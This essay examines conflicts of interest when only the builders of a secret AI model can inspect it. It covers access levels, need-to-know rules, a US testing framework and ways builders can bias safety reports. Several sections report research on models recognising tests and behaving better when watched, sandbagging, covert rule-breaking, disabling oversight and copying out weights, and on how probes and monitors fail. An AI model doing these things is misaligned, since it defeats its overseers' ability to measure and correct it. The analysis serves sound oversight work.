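# Conflicts of interest when only the model-building team can inspect a secret AI system

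## White-box access, need-to-know and the conflict they create

An advanced AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by training the model on data. Before putting a model to use, developers test whether it can do dangerous things, such as helping someone break into a computer network, and whether it pursues goals that nobody intended. In many industries someone other than the manufacturer can repeat such tests, but a secret AI project may have no such person. The rules that protect the model from spies can leave the team that trains it, the builders, as the only people able to look inside it. Because the builders are also responsible for delivering the model on time, whoever approves its use then relies on a safety judgment from people with an interest in the outcome.

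The problem would be most serious in a project that a state runs or backs. This case is hypothetical, because by December 2026 no government had acknowledged training a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) in secret, and no news outlet had confirmed such a project. Most of the evidence about AI comes from private companies, which guard their models for commercial reasons and under looser rules than a state would impose.

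### Degrees of access

With black-box access, a reviewer sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, sometimes including the reasoning text it writes before answering. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. White-box access lets the reviewer inspect and change all of the internals.

A reviewer may want to know whether a model can name the flaw in a piece of security software. A black-box reviewer has to ask repeatedly, and if the right answer comes up once in a thousand tries, 500 tries will miss it about 61% of the time (0.999^500). A grey-box reviewer can read log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. If the answer is one word, this reviewer can see the one-in-a-thousand chance with a single query. A white-box reviewer can alter the activations, the numbers that the model computes while it processes an input, and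 see whether the model then gives an answer that ordinary questioning never produced. Gradients, which show how the output would shift if each weight changed slightly, help guide that search.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels that combine these depths of access with the amount of information a developer hands over. The paper addresses a gap in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. The match between the proposed levels and the code's standards is the researchers' own interpretation.

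| Level | Access to the model | Information, with an example | Standard in the EU code | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal: the developer's bare assertions about its internal tests | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial: test methods, sample sizes, confidence intervals | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
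| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive: full internal test reports and transcripts | More innovative | A step-change in capability, or a deployment decision that depends on the tests |

White-box access doesn't by itself include the training data, which Charnock and colleagues class as information about the model. A developer can therefore let an outsider inspect the model's internals but withhold the data. Access to checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) is also separate from white-box access, because a developer can let an outsider query a checkpoint without revealing its internals.

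AL3 is listed under "more innovative" because frontier AI companies often give outside evaluators only black-box access and little time, even with commercial models that are about to be released publicly. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. So the builders already have a near-monopoly on access to the internals without state secrecy, and secrecy would entrench it.

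### How an access list closes

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set three conditions for access to classified information in the United States. An agency must find the person eligible (roughly, give them a clearance), the person must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they must have a need-to-know, meaning that their official task requires this particular information. An engineer who works on submarines therefore has no right to read classified information about satellites, even with a top-secret clearance.

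A special access programme restricts access further, with its own access list and safeguards beyond the usual ones for its level of classification. The 2009 order reserved such programmes for cases where the number of people with access would be "reasonably small".

Suppose a state trains a frontier model inside such a programme. Officials treat the weights as the most important secret, because anyone who steals them has the model. They then limit access to people whose work requires the weights. The builders need them to train the model, so they have access from the first day, as do the staff who run and guard the machines. The director who will approve deployment can work from a report and so doesn't need access.

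The evaluator's need for white-box access is harder to establish. A security officer can reasonably argue that testers type questions and read answers, so a query interface is enough. The evaluator can object that the internals hold evidence that the outputs don't, but can't show this for the model in question without first inspecting its internals. The builders could settle the point, but their deadline gives them a reason not to.

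The security officer also has an incentive to restrict access. Each person added to the access list could leak the secret, and Charnock and colleagues list real dangers: someone with activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of a model, even its weights, and evaluators who work for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. If a secret gets out, people will ask who approved the access, but they are much less likely to trace a missed flaw back to an access list that kept a second team from looking.

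This argument is inferred from how the rules work, and no known AI programme has supplied a history to check it against. Need-to-know also doesn't make the result inevitable. If a programme counts independent evaluation as one of its tasks, its evaluators have a need to know. For companies, Charnock and colleagues suggest "least privilege" access, which limits evaluators to the information their role requires. This is effectively need-to-know, and it gives evaluators access because somebody has already decided that their role exists. In a young secret project, the builders' own managers are likely to draw up the list of tasks.

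### Builder, evaluator, decision-maker

Deploying a model involves three jobs. A builder trains it, an evaluator finds out what it can do and how it behaves, and a decision-maker approves or refuses its use. The decision-maker may be a minister, a general or a company board, and rarely works with the model directly.

If a model writes working attack code in a test two weeks before launch, the model may be dangerous, or the test may be badly made, which is fairly common. When the evaluator is a separate person, the builder has to persuade someone who loses nothing if the launch is delayed, and the decision-maker can hear both of them. When the builder is also the evaluator, the argument happens within one team, or one person's mind, and the decision-maker hears only the outcome, without learning that there was a dispute.

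When the same team builds and evaluates the system, the project also loses the ideas a second team would bring. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders bring methods the developer's staff didn't think of and can expose blind spots. If outsiders can rerun the tests, the developer also can't simply report its best runs. A safety team that reports to the same director as the builders recovers some of these ideas, but both teams still work under the director's deadline, so the result is still a self-assessment.

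This problem is usually called a conflict of interest. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), an article for doctors by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, gives a standard definition of the term as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary one. For a doctor, the primary interest might be the patient's health and the secondary one a fee. For a builder who also evaluates the model, the primary interest is whether the model is safe enough, and the secondary ones include the delivery date, a career, a budget and perhaps a lead over a rival country. Secondary interests are usually legitimate in themselves, as Thompson pointed out, and builders are supposed to want to finish on time.

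Since the definition concerns conditions, a conflict exists before anyone has judged anything, even if the judgment turns out to be right. It differs from dishonesty, where a builder knows that the model failed and writes that it passed, and from incompetence, where a builder runs the wrong test for lack of skill. An honest and highly skilled builder can still have a conflict of interest, so punishing dishonesty or hiring better engineers won't remove it.

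Medicine often settles for having doctors disclose their fees so that readers can discount their claims accordingly. Disclosure does little in a closed project. Everyone on the access list already knows that the builders want to ship, but without a second measurement to compare, they can't tell how far to discount the builders' results.

### A few dozen people in a silo

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI development, has predicted that the need-to-know list could be very short. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, he saw a good chance that someone would train artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2030, and he expected its existence to stay secret for some months. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human specialists at every cognitive task. During those months, "only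 a few dozen people" would be responsible for making the newest systems trustworthy and working out whether they were. A similarly tiny group of company leaders and selected officials would read the reports and choose which worries to dismiss.

The few dozen people in his forecast are mostly safety staff, such as OpenAI's Preparedness team. Evaluators and builders would therefore still be different people, but they would share a silo and an employer, and nobody outside could contradict them.

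His reasons are mostly about incentives. Project leaders will fear that the public will turn against them, that competitors will race harder, and that the government will shut them down. He compares them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid the atomic bomb from Congress partly for fear of losing their funding. Secrecy will also get easier as AI systems automate research, because fewer humans will have to know. He expects the leaders to bring in the White House for protection, since a president who is already part of the project will treat a whistleblower as a traitor. The White House will hesitate to call in outside experts because any of them might leak.

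He worries most about faults that lead a system to prevent people from noticing them. He expects at least a few of these in a hurried project, and a single one could be catastrophic. He thinks the most likely outcome is that superhuman systems won't have the goals their makers intended, but the small group in charge will believe they do, partly because its members are motivated to think they haven't been taking huge risks.

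The argument rests on incentives and one large historical analogy. Kokotajlo says he is "not confident" in it, though he trusts it more than any particular set of policies. He says it would fail if training AGI required something hard to hide, such as continual learning from millions of customers, because the project would not stay secret. A footnote gives rough percentages for the different ways a system could go wrong, but their labels don't match his list and they add up to 95%, so it is better not to rely on them.

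One of his points weakens the case for secrecy. He used to think openness would speed up the race, but he has changed his mind. He now expects rivals to race anyway and China's government to find out by spying, much as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. If he's right, keeping a system's capabilities and safety case secret mostly shuts out the people who might have checked the work. His argument doesn't extend to the weights, which he would still keep from terrorists.

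### How near present arrangements come

On 2 June 2026, US President Trump ordered a process that lets someone other than the builder test a frontier AI model before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. The order does not specify whether access means a query interface or the weights.

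The White House finished the framework by the start of August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and an official explained that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were or who was on the list of trusted partners. Neither side has to publish results or disclose that it took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model.

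Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents on 1 September. In Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it objected that the executive branch was choosing, without oversight from Congress or outside experts, which companies could release products. The order rules out mandatory licensing, so "choosing" is the plaintiff's reading of a formally voluntary scheme. The government sent 132 pages in September, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

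On 30 October the government withheld all 30 remaining records, 60 pages in total, including a seven-page text of the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but The Information also reported the refusal, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, and added that it came despite an agreement in September. Twenty-eight of the records were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access. The government withheld the framework text partly under the national security exemption, which covers only classified records. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August.

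A Semafor columnist gave a less worrying explanation, arguing that there isn't much to hide yet because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the government mainly wants a head start on cyber capabilities that it would keep private anyway. The document's length of seven pages would fit that explanation, though a short document can still set strict terms.

Either way, one important difference from Kokotajlo's silo is that the framework has the company build the system and the government inspect it, so a second party sees it even if the public can't learn what that party finds. A state project would lose that separation because the government would do both. It might also never trigger the 30-day window, which counts back from a release, because a secret project may not plan one. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from METR, a non-profit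 that tests frontier models, made the broader point that a developer's own staff can misuse a model, thieves can steal it, and the model itself can misbehave, all before any test that waits for release.

Six firms that signed a voluntary accord with the White House each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. How much those auditors learn will depend on whether the companies give them more than query access.

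The closest classified parallel to the scenario is the adaptation of commercial models. Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that the Pentagon has begun to deploy "military-tuned" frontier models. Two contractors plan to run a commercial AI cloud inside data centres accredited for secret intelligence, according to Constantin's *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (2026). The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, relaying MIT Technology Review, describes a plan to train military versions of commercial models on material such as surveillance reports. Company staff would have access to the data only in rare cases and with a clearance.

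None of this amounts to a secret project to build a frontier model from scratch, but further training changes a model, so outside tests of the commercial original would no longer show how the military version behaves. Somebody would have to test the new version, and the people who know the original best would not have access to it by default.

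## What a reviewer without access to the internals cannot check

Suppose a secret project lets a second team test its model, but only through a query interface. That team can prove that the model is able to do something dangerous by getting it to produce, for example, one working piece of attack code. Showing that the model is unable to do it is much harder, because a hundred failures may mean only that the testers asked badly or that the model held back.

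Claims about behaviour are even harder to check. If the builders report that the model refused every harmful request, a reviewer can repeat the requests and get the same refusals. But the decision-maker needs to know whether the model will refuse once it is in use, and the test refusals are good evidence only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.

### The 2024 dispute over black-box audits

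Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, objected to query-only audits partly because nobody can try every input. Testers have to guess which ones matter, so they can miss rare failures such as backdoors, where a hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour. They also can't tell whether a behaviour comes from the model or from the filters around it. Builders who know the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

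According to Casper and colleagues, a reviewer who can only query a model can run test sets and try hand-written attacks, but can't run gradient-guided attacks, study the internals or fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). What the paper calls "de facto white-box" access lets reviewers run any procedure they like on the model without being able to copy its weights.

mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a reply from a working auditor of algorithms, held that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and that working out why is a job for engineers. If an algorithm consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, its internal reasoning doesn't matter, and the best evidence is the record of how it treated real people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) took black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and added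 that its results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice.

That guarantee covers only the inputs that testers send. Test inputs rarely look exactly like real ones, and current language models can often distinguish the two. An undeployed model also has no record of real cases to study.

### When a model recognises the test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested evaluation awareness. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) takes these figures from Anthropic's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. A reviewer who relied on the model's own words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. *Like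 US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study of six models by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared the models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in anonymised logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

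The model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. It succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when it guessed correctly and in 22.8% when it assumed that it should resist malicious instructions planted in the material. Although the researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly, the result makes it hard to correct for awareness of being tested by lowering every good score. The result also depended on usage logs, which outsiders don't have and which don't yet exist for a model awaiting deployment.

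### Editing the written reasoning

OpenAI's o3 writes out its reasoning before it acts, so a researcher who can edit that text can find out whether reasoning about being tested changes what the model does next. Apollo Research tried this in a joint project with OpenAI, counting covert actions (roughly, cases where the model broke a rule or withheld information and hid it). Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it.

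The starting rates differ, presumably because researchers can remove such reasoning only where the model has written it, and insert it only where the model hasn't. If so, removing the reasoning closed nearly the whole gap between the two groups and inserting it closed about half, which means the reasoning caused a good part of the better behaviour.

An outsider can't correct for the effect. Suppose that o3 recognised 80% of tests. With these figures, an outsider would measure 0.8 × 13.2% + 0.2 × 24.2%, or about 15.4%, while the rate in comparable situations outside a test would be nearer 24%. To correct the measurement, the outsider would need to know how often the model recognises a test and how much that changes its behaviour, and may not be able to learn either from the outputs.

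Apollo points out that standard black-box access doesn't allow such edits. A developer could permit them without sharing the weights, but they work only when the suspicion appears in the text the model produces.

### Reading the activations

To find suspicions that the model doesn't write down, researchers often use a probe, a simple measure built from the model's activations. They run the model on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that resemble ordinary use, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

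v = mean(a_test) − mean(a_use)

The result, v, is a direction in activation space. For a new prompt with activations a, the score a · v / ‖v‖ is higher the more a resembles the activations from the test prompts.

Anthropic applied a probe of this kind to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, along with an "activation verbaliser", which translates activations into short English descriptions. Staff had first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned evaluation or monitoring. Of the remaining turns in automated audits, 83.0% contained no sign of awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed it in some form.

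The awareness appeared only in the internals in 6.5% of all turns, only in the model's writing in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%, which together make up the 7.6%. Someone who read everything the model wrote would therefore have found it in 1.1% of turns, about a seventh of those where it appeared. As a control, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from its own staff's coding sessions and found signs of awareness in only seven.

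In one audit scenario, the model played a shopping assistant for a fictional darknet market, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, citing nuclear proliferation, and didn't mention a test. The verbaliser described the model's internal state as "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". The model might well have refused a real buyer too, but a reviewer can't tell from the transcript.

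*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that puts a model's activations into words. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, a second copy turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for a close match. The reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the original activations. An outside team would need the model's weights to build such a tool, because both halves start as copies of the model under study.

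The verbaliser's descriptions can include false details, such as a king the input never mentioned, and nobody can check them by observing what the model "really" believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore relied on indirect checks. The descriptions mentioned awareness of being tested more often for tests than for real traffic, and less often after the researchers made a test more realistic.

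Anthropic found its probe noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built 36 probes for each model by changing only the wording that announced a test or ordinary use. Across four models from the Qwen2.5 family, larger models appeared more aware of tests under one wording (a correlation of +0.94 with size) and less aware under another (−0.82). Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. This is a single-author preprint on small models, so the figures may not hold for a frontier system, but they are a good reason to distrust any result from a single wording.

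*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from real conversations in all six open models studied. But the probe scores barely predicted which responses would mention a test. The correlations were below 0.19, and most were no better than those for a random direction. Either these models often recognise a test without mentioning it, or the probes are measuring something else.

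### Steering the model

A probe can show that a model's activations differ between tests and ordinary use, but not whether the difference affects behaviour. Researchers test this by steering the model, which means adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one while it runs.

Anthropic suppressed internal directions linked to being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed in an early version of Mythos Preview. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and the overall rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below that of Claude Opus 4.6 without steering. This evidence is fairly reassuring, but an outsider with only query access could not have produced or repeated it.

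Steering can also do worse than a well-chosen prompt. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Steering with features, which are more interpretable directions found by a separate tool, recovered at most 25%. Adding a short text suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83%.

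Steering with a feature labeled "Japanese emoticons" recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy, so the labels were a poor guide to what the steering did. The added text may not work on a model that underperforms for its own reasons, because the researchers had instructed this one to underperform.

### Fine-tuning and comparing checkpoints

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a serious problem for a reviewer who has to confirm that a model lacks a dangerous skill. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, measured how well auditors detect it. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability unless a password appeared in the prompt. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by prompting, reading transcripts and using probes. It found one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

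The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task was, however, enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, which is why the team struggled to tell them apart. For a decision about dangerous capabilities, recovering the hidden skill matters more than proving that the model hid it. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag without being deliberately trained to.

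Checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, can show when a behaviour appeared. Heidari and colleagues could study this in the Olmo models because checkpoints from several stages are public. The internal distinction between tests and ordinary use already existed in the base model, which had learned only to predict text, and became clearer after the first round of fine-tuning. In the larger Olmo model, the share of responses with any hint of test awareness rose from 0.9% in the base version to 6.1% in the final one.

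Anthropic made a similar comparison for Mythos Preview. Staff cut off transcripts just before the finished model had misbehaved, then had both the base model and the finished model continue them. Cheating on tasks and overstepping instructions had increased most during the later training, while deception and destructive actions had decreased modestly. Anthropic cautions that the transcripts may have made the base model more likely to misbehave. In some cases, staff traced a behaviour to particular training examples by searching for key phrases. A reviewer needs at least two checkpoints to challenge a builder's claim that training made a model more honest, and needs the training data to find out why the change happened.

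### The case for outside tests and the interests behind the argument

Black-box tests have still found serious problems. Apollo has reported models disabling oversight mechanisms, trying to copy out their own weights and deliberately underperforming.

Outsiders can sometimes measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The author spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. The experiment shows how the model behaves when told it is being tested, but not how often it recognises a test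 without being told.

Apollo evaluates models for the leading AI companies and would benefit from the deeper access it recommends. Three of its staff co-wrote the 2024 paper with Casper, and when Apollo announced that paper, it described interpretability-based evaluation as "a core part" of its vision. This interest is a reason to be cautious about Apollo's claim that evaluators must assume awareness distorts every black-box result. The claim also goes further than the evidence. The o3 experiment is harder to discount, because OpenAI took part and had no obvious reason to make its own model look worse.

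### What the decision-maker has to take on trust

Heidari and colleagues cite an Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment, because the model's outputs so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable. In such a case, the decision-maker has to rely on the developer's own analysis of the internals.

Outside readers can point out gaps in Anthropic's published analysis, but they need Anthropic to fill them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three recent models. The card gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how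 much. The steering results for the earlier Mythos Preview also have a gap, because Anthropic ran those experiments on an early version rather than the finished model. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic has also acknowledged in a risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

In a secret project, the decision-maker might receive a similar report with no outside readers to question it. If the builders wrote that suppressing test awareness had only a "modest" effect, nobody else could rerun the experiment or look for a direction with a larger effect. An independent check is more important because these methods are immature, and honest researchers can get opposite answers from the same models by wording their prompts differently. A second team could look for that problem by building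 its own probes, but only with access to the activations.

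## How the builders' choices shape a safety result

A safety result depends on many decisions, and in a secret project the builders make most of them. Suppose such a project is six weeks from launch, and the director wants to know whether the model could break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The builders have to decide what to test, which version of the model to use, how hard to push it and how to interpret the results. They may be able to defend every decision and still reach a "safe" verdict that another team wouldn't have reached.

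*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI companies report tests for chemical and biological dangers. Its checklist, developed in consultation with 23 experts, covers much of what a reviewer would want to know about the builders' choices. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could fully describe a poor test and still meet it.

### From the test plan to the first result

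The builders start by choosing which hazards to test for. Under a deadline, they are more likely to run tests they already have than to build new ones. For example, the team may have a set of hacking puzzles but no way to measure whether the model can move through a network undetected for days. If it runs only the puzzles, the results won't show whether the model can do the second. The omission is also hard to find later, because a test that nobody ran has no logs. A reviewer would have to look through earlier drafts of the test plan and ask why an item disappeared.

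A test's difficulty also affects the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, suggests that reviewers check whether tests are too easy to give a warning or too hard to detect a real danger. A very hard test suits a team in a hurry, because the model will fail it and look harmless. McCaslin and colleagues report that when OpenAI tested o3, it replaced the multiple-choice questions in a published benchmark on laboratory protocols with open-ended ones. OpenAI wanted a harder and more realistic test, and the change may well have improved it. But a reader who doesn't know about the change can't compare the score with published ones.

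The builders also choose which checkpoint to test. Training may continue until shortly before launch, while good tests take weeks, so the builders are tempted to test an earlier version and assume that the final one behaves the same way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. The researchers submitted two versions of a model called Aya-Vision-32B to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between anonymous answers. Both versions had looked strong on the developer's internal measures, but they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. These ratings measure quality and have wide margins of error, so they don't show how much a dangerous capability would vary.

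A reviewer can fairly easily check whether the builders tested the deployed model if the test log contains a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file of weights. If it doesn't match the deployed file's fingerprint, the builders tested a different model. The reviewer also needs to know which safeguards were on during the test. McCaslin and colleagues warn that some developers report results only for models with safeguards, which makes the models look less dangerous than they would be if someone got around those safeguards.

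The amount of elicitation can change a result even more. A model that finds a working attack in 2% of independent attempts has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and about an 87% chance in a hundred. A team with little time may stop at ten, though a real attacker would have no reason to. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) adds that a larger budget of text, turns and tool use can change which strategies an agent adopts, as well as how often it succeeds.

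Computing records would show how many attempts the builders allowed. A reviewer could also compare how hard they worked on dangerous skills with how hard they worked on skills they wanted to advertise. If engineers spent a month improving the model's score on a coding benchmark and two days trying to get it to write attack code, its score for attack code probably understates what it can do.

The team also has to decide when to stop testing. If the model misbehaves in none of 30 runs, the true rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 clean runs, that upper limit falls to about 1%. A team facing a deadline is inclined to think 30 runs are enough, especially when the results are good, but it has a reason to check the set-up and run the test again when they are bad.

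The best of several noisy scores is, on average, higher than a single score. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to Chatbot Arena, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069. A developer who published only the better score would have gained 17 points by chance. The researchers also counted 27 private versions that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4. In their simulation, testing 20 versions and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points.

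Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic. The same arithmetic applies when builders want a low score on a test of how dangerous their system is. To detect selective reporting, a reviewer needs the time and result of every run, including those the builders abandoned.

### From the first result to the sign-off

Suppose that in one run the model connects to a server outside the test environment. An engineer finds a misconfigured firewall, blames it and marks the run as invalid. The engineer may be right, but the team has a strong reason to look for faults in the test setup when the model fails and little reason to look when it passes. Even if faults cause false alarms and false passes equally often, the team will remove mostly false alarms. The approaching deadline also makes a convenient explanation easier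 to accept.

The way builders handle refusals can also change the result, though less visibly. If the model refuses to write attack code, the builders can exclude the answer, try again or count it as a failure. Counting it as a failure lowers the measured capability, although the model may still be able to write the code for someone who finds the right wording. Vaccaro recommends that researchers fix the rule for refused and malformed answers before they collect any data. A reviewer should ask for a list of excluded runs with the reasons and dates, and check whether anyone examined the passing runs as carefully as the excluded ones.

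Thresholds raise a similar problem. Suppose the model solves 15, 17, 18, 19 and 21 of 40 hacking tasks in five runs. The average is 45% and the best run is 52.5%. If the limit is 50%, the builders can call the model safe by the average or dangerous by the best run. If they choose the limit after seeing these numbers, they can also argue for 40% or 60%. With so few tasks, a different selection could move the average by several points, so a result this close to the limit should be tested again. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that reviewers concentrate on rerunning surprising results and those near a threshold.

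A reviewer can compare the date the threshold was set with the date of the first result, counting trial runs. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which results would indicate a dangerous capability and which would rule it out. They also want developers to report what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they wrote this down in advance.

Finally, somebody has to reduce hundreds of pages to a summary for the director. The first page could truthfully say that the model did not complete a full attack, while an appendix reports that it completed nine of the ten steps. The director may then approve a model that needs only a little human help to complete an attack. Earlier drafts and comments could show a reviewer what the authors removed. It would also be useful to know whether staff disagreed about the results and how long they had to interpret them before deployment,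 both of which are on the checklist by McCaslin and colleagues.

The summary can also present weak evidence as a strong claim. The Frontier Model Forum wants reviewers to catch faults such as using supporting data selectively and treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. It also acknowledges that documents describe how a test was supposed to work, so someone who reads only documents can miss errors in how the builders ran it.

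### How small choices add up

If the builders had three reasonable options at each of seven steps, they could reach a verdict in 2,187 (3^7) different ways. Vaccaro tested how much such choices matter in an experiment of roughly this scale. She examined whether language models show anchoring, a human tendency to shift estimates towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings, the results ranged from strong shifts towards the number to strong shifts away from it. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robust finding.

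Vaccaro's explanation applies to both anchoring and hacking, though the two are very different and the results of a well-designed safety test might vary much less. Experiments on people are expensive, so researchers can try only a few versions. Another version of an experiment on an AI agent may take seconds and cost pennies, and most of the abandoned versions never appear in the published paper. Someone who tried fifteen prompts before choosing one hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, but readers need to know about the fourteen that were rejected.

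She proposes that researchers preregister their studies, committing to their methods before collecting data, and disclose what they tried during development. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points to a weakness in ordinary preregistration: researchers can run an existing model as often as they like and then "preregister" the analysis that worked. As the title suggests, the commitment is more convincing if they make it before the model exists. A secret project could similarly fix its test plan before the final checkpoint finishes training, although the builders could still learn a lot by trying the plan on earlier checkpoints.

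The builders control the computers that hold almost all of the evidence a reviewer would need. They may delete failed runs to save space, without meaning to hide anything. Unless someone required them to keep the records, a later reviewer might find only the test that passed.

### What a "safe" report is worth

Bayes' theorem can quantify how much these choices weaken a report. Suppose that 20% of models like this one have the hazard, and that the test misses it 10% of the time and raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless models. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones for a frontier model.

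Let p be the prior chance of the hazard, m the miss rate, f the false-alarm rate and e the share of alarms that the builders explain away. After a "safe" report, the chance that the model has the hazard is:

P(hazard | "safe") = p[m + e(1 − m)] / {p[m + e(1 − m)] + (1 − p)[(1 − f) + ef]}

With honest reporting, e is zero, and the result is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72), or 2.7%. If the builders explain away half of all alarms, real and false, it rises to 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.76), or 12.6%. If they explain away every alarm, every model gets a "safe" report and the chance stays at 20%, so the director learns nothing from the report.

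A team that keeps testing until it gets a pass needs a slightly different formula. With up to n independent tests, the chance that a hazardous model gets at least one pass is 1 − (1 − m)^n, and the chance for a harmless model is 1 − f^n:

P(hazard | any pass) = p[1 − (1 − m)^n] / {p[1 − (1 − m)^n] + (1 − p)(1 − f^n)}

The chance of a hazard after a "safe" report is 6.4% with up to three tests and 14% with up to ten. Repeating the identical test would usually help the builders less, because the same flaw would tend to produce the same result each time.

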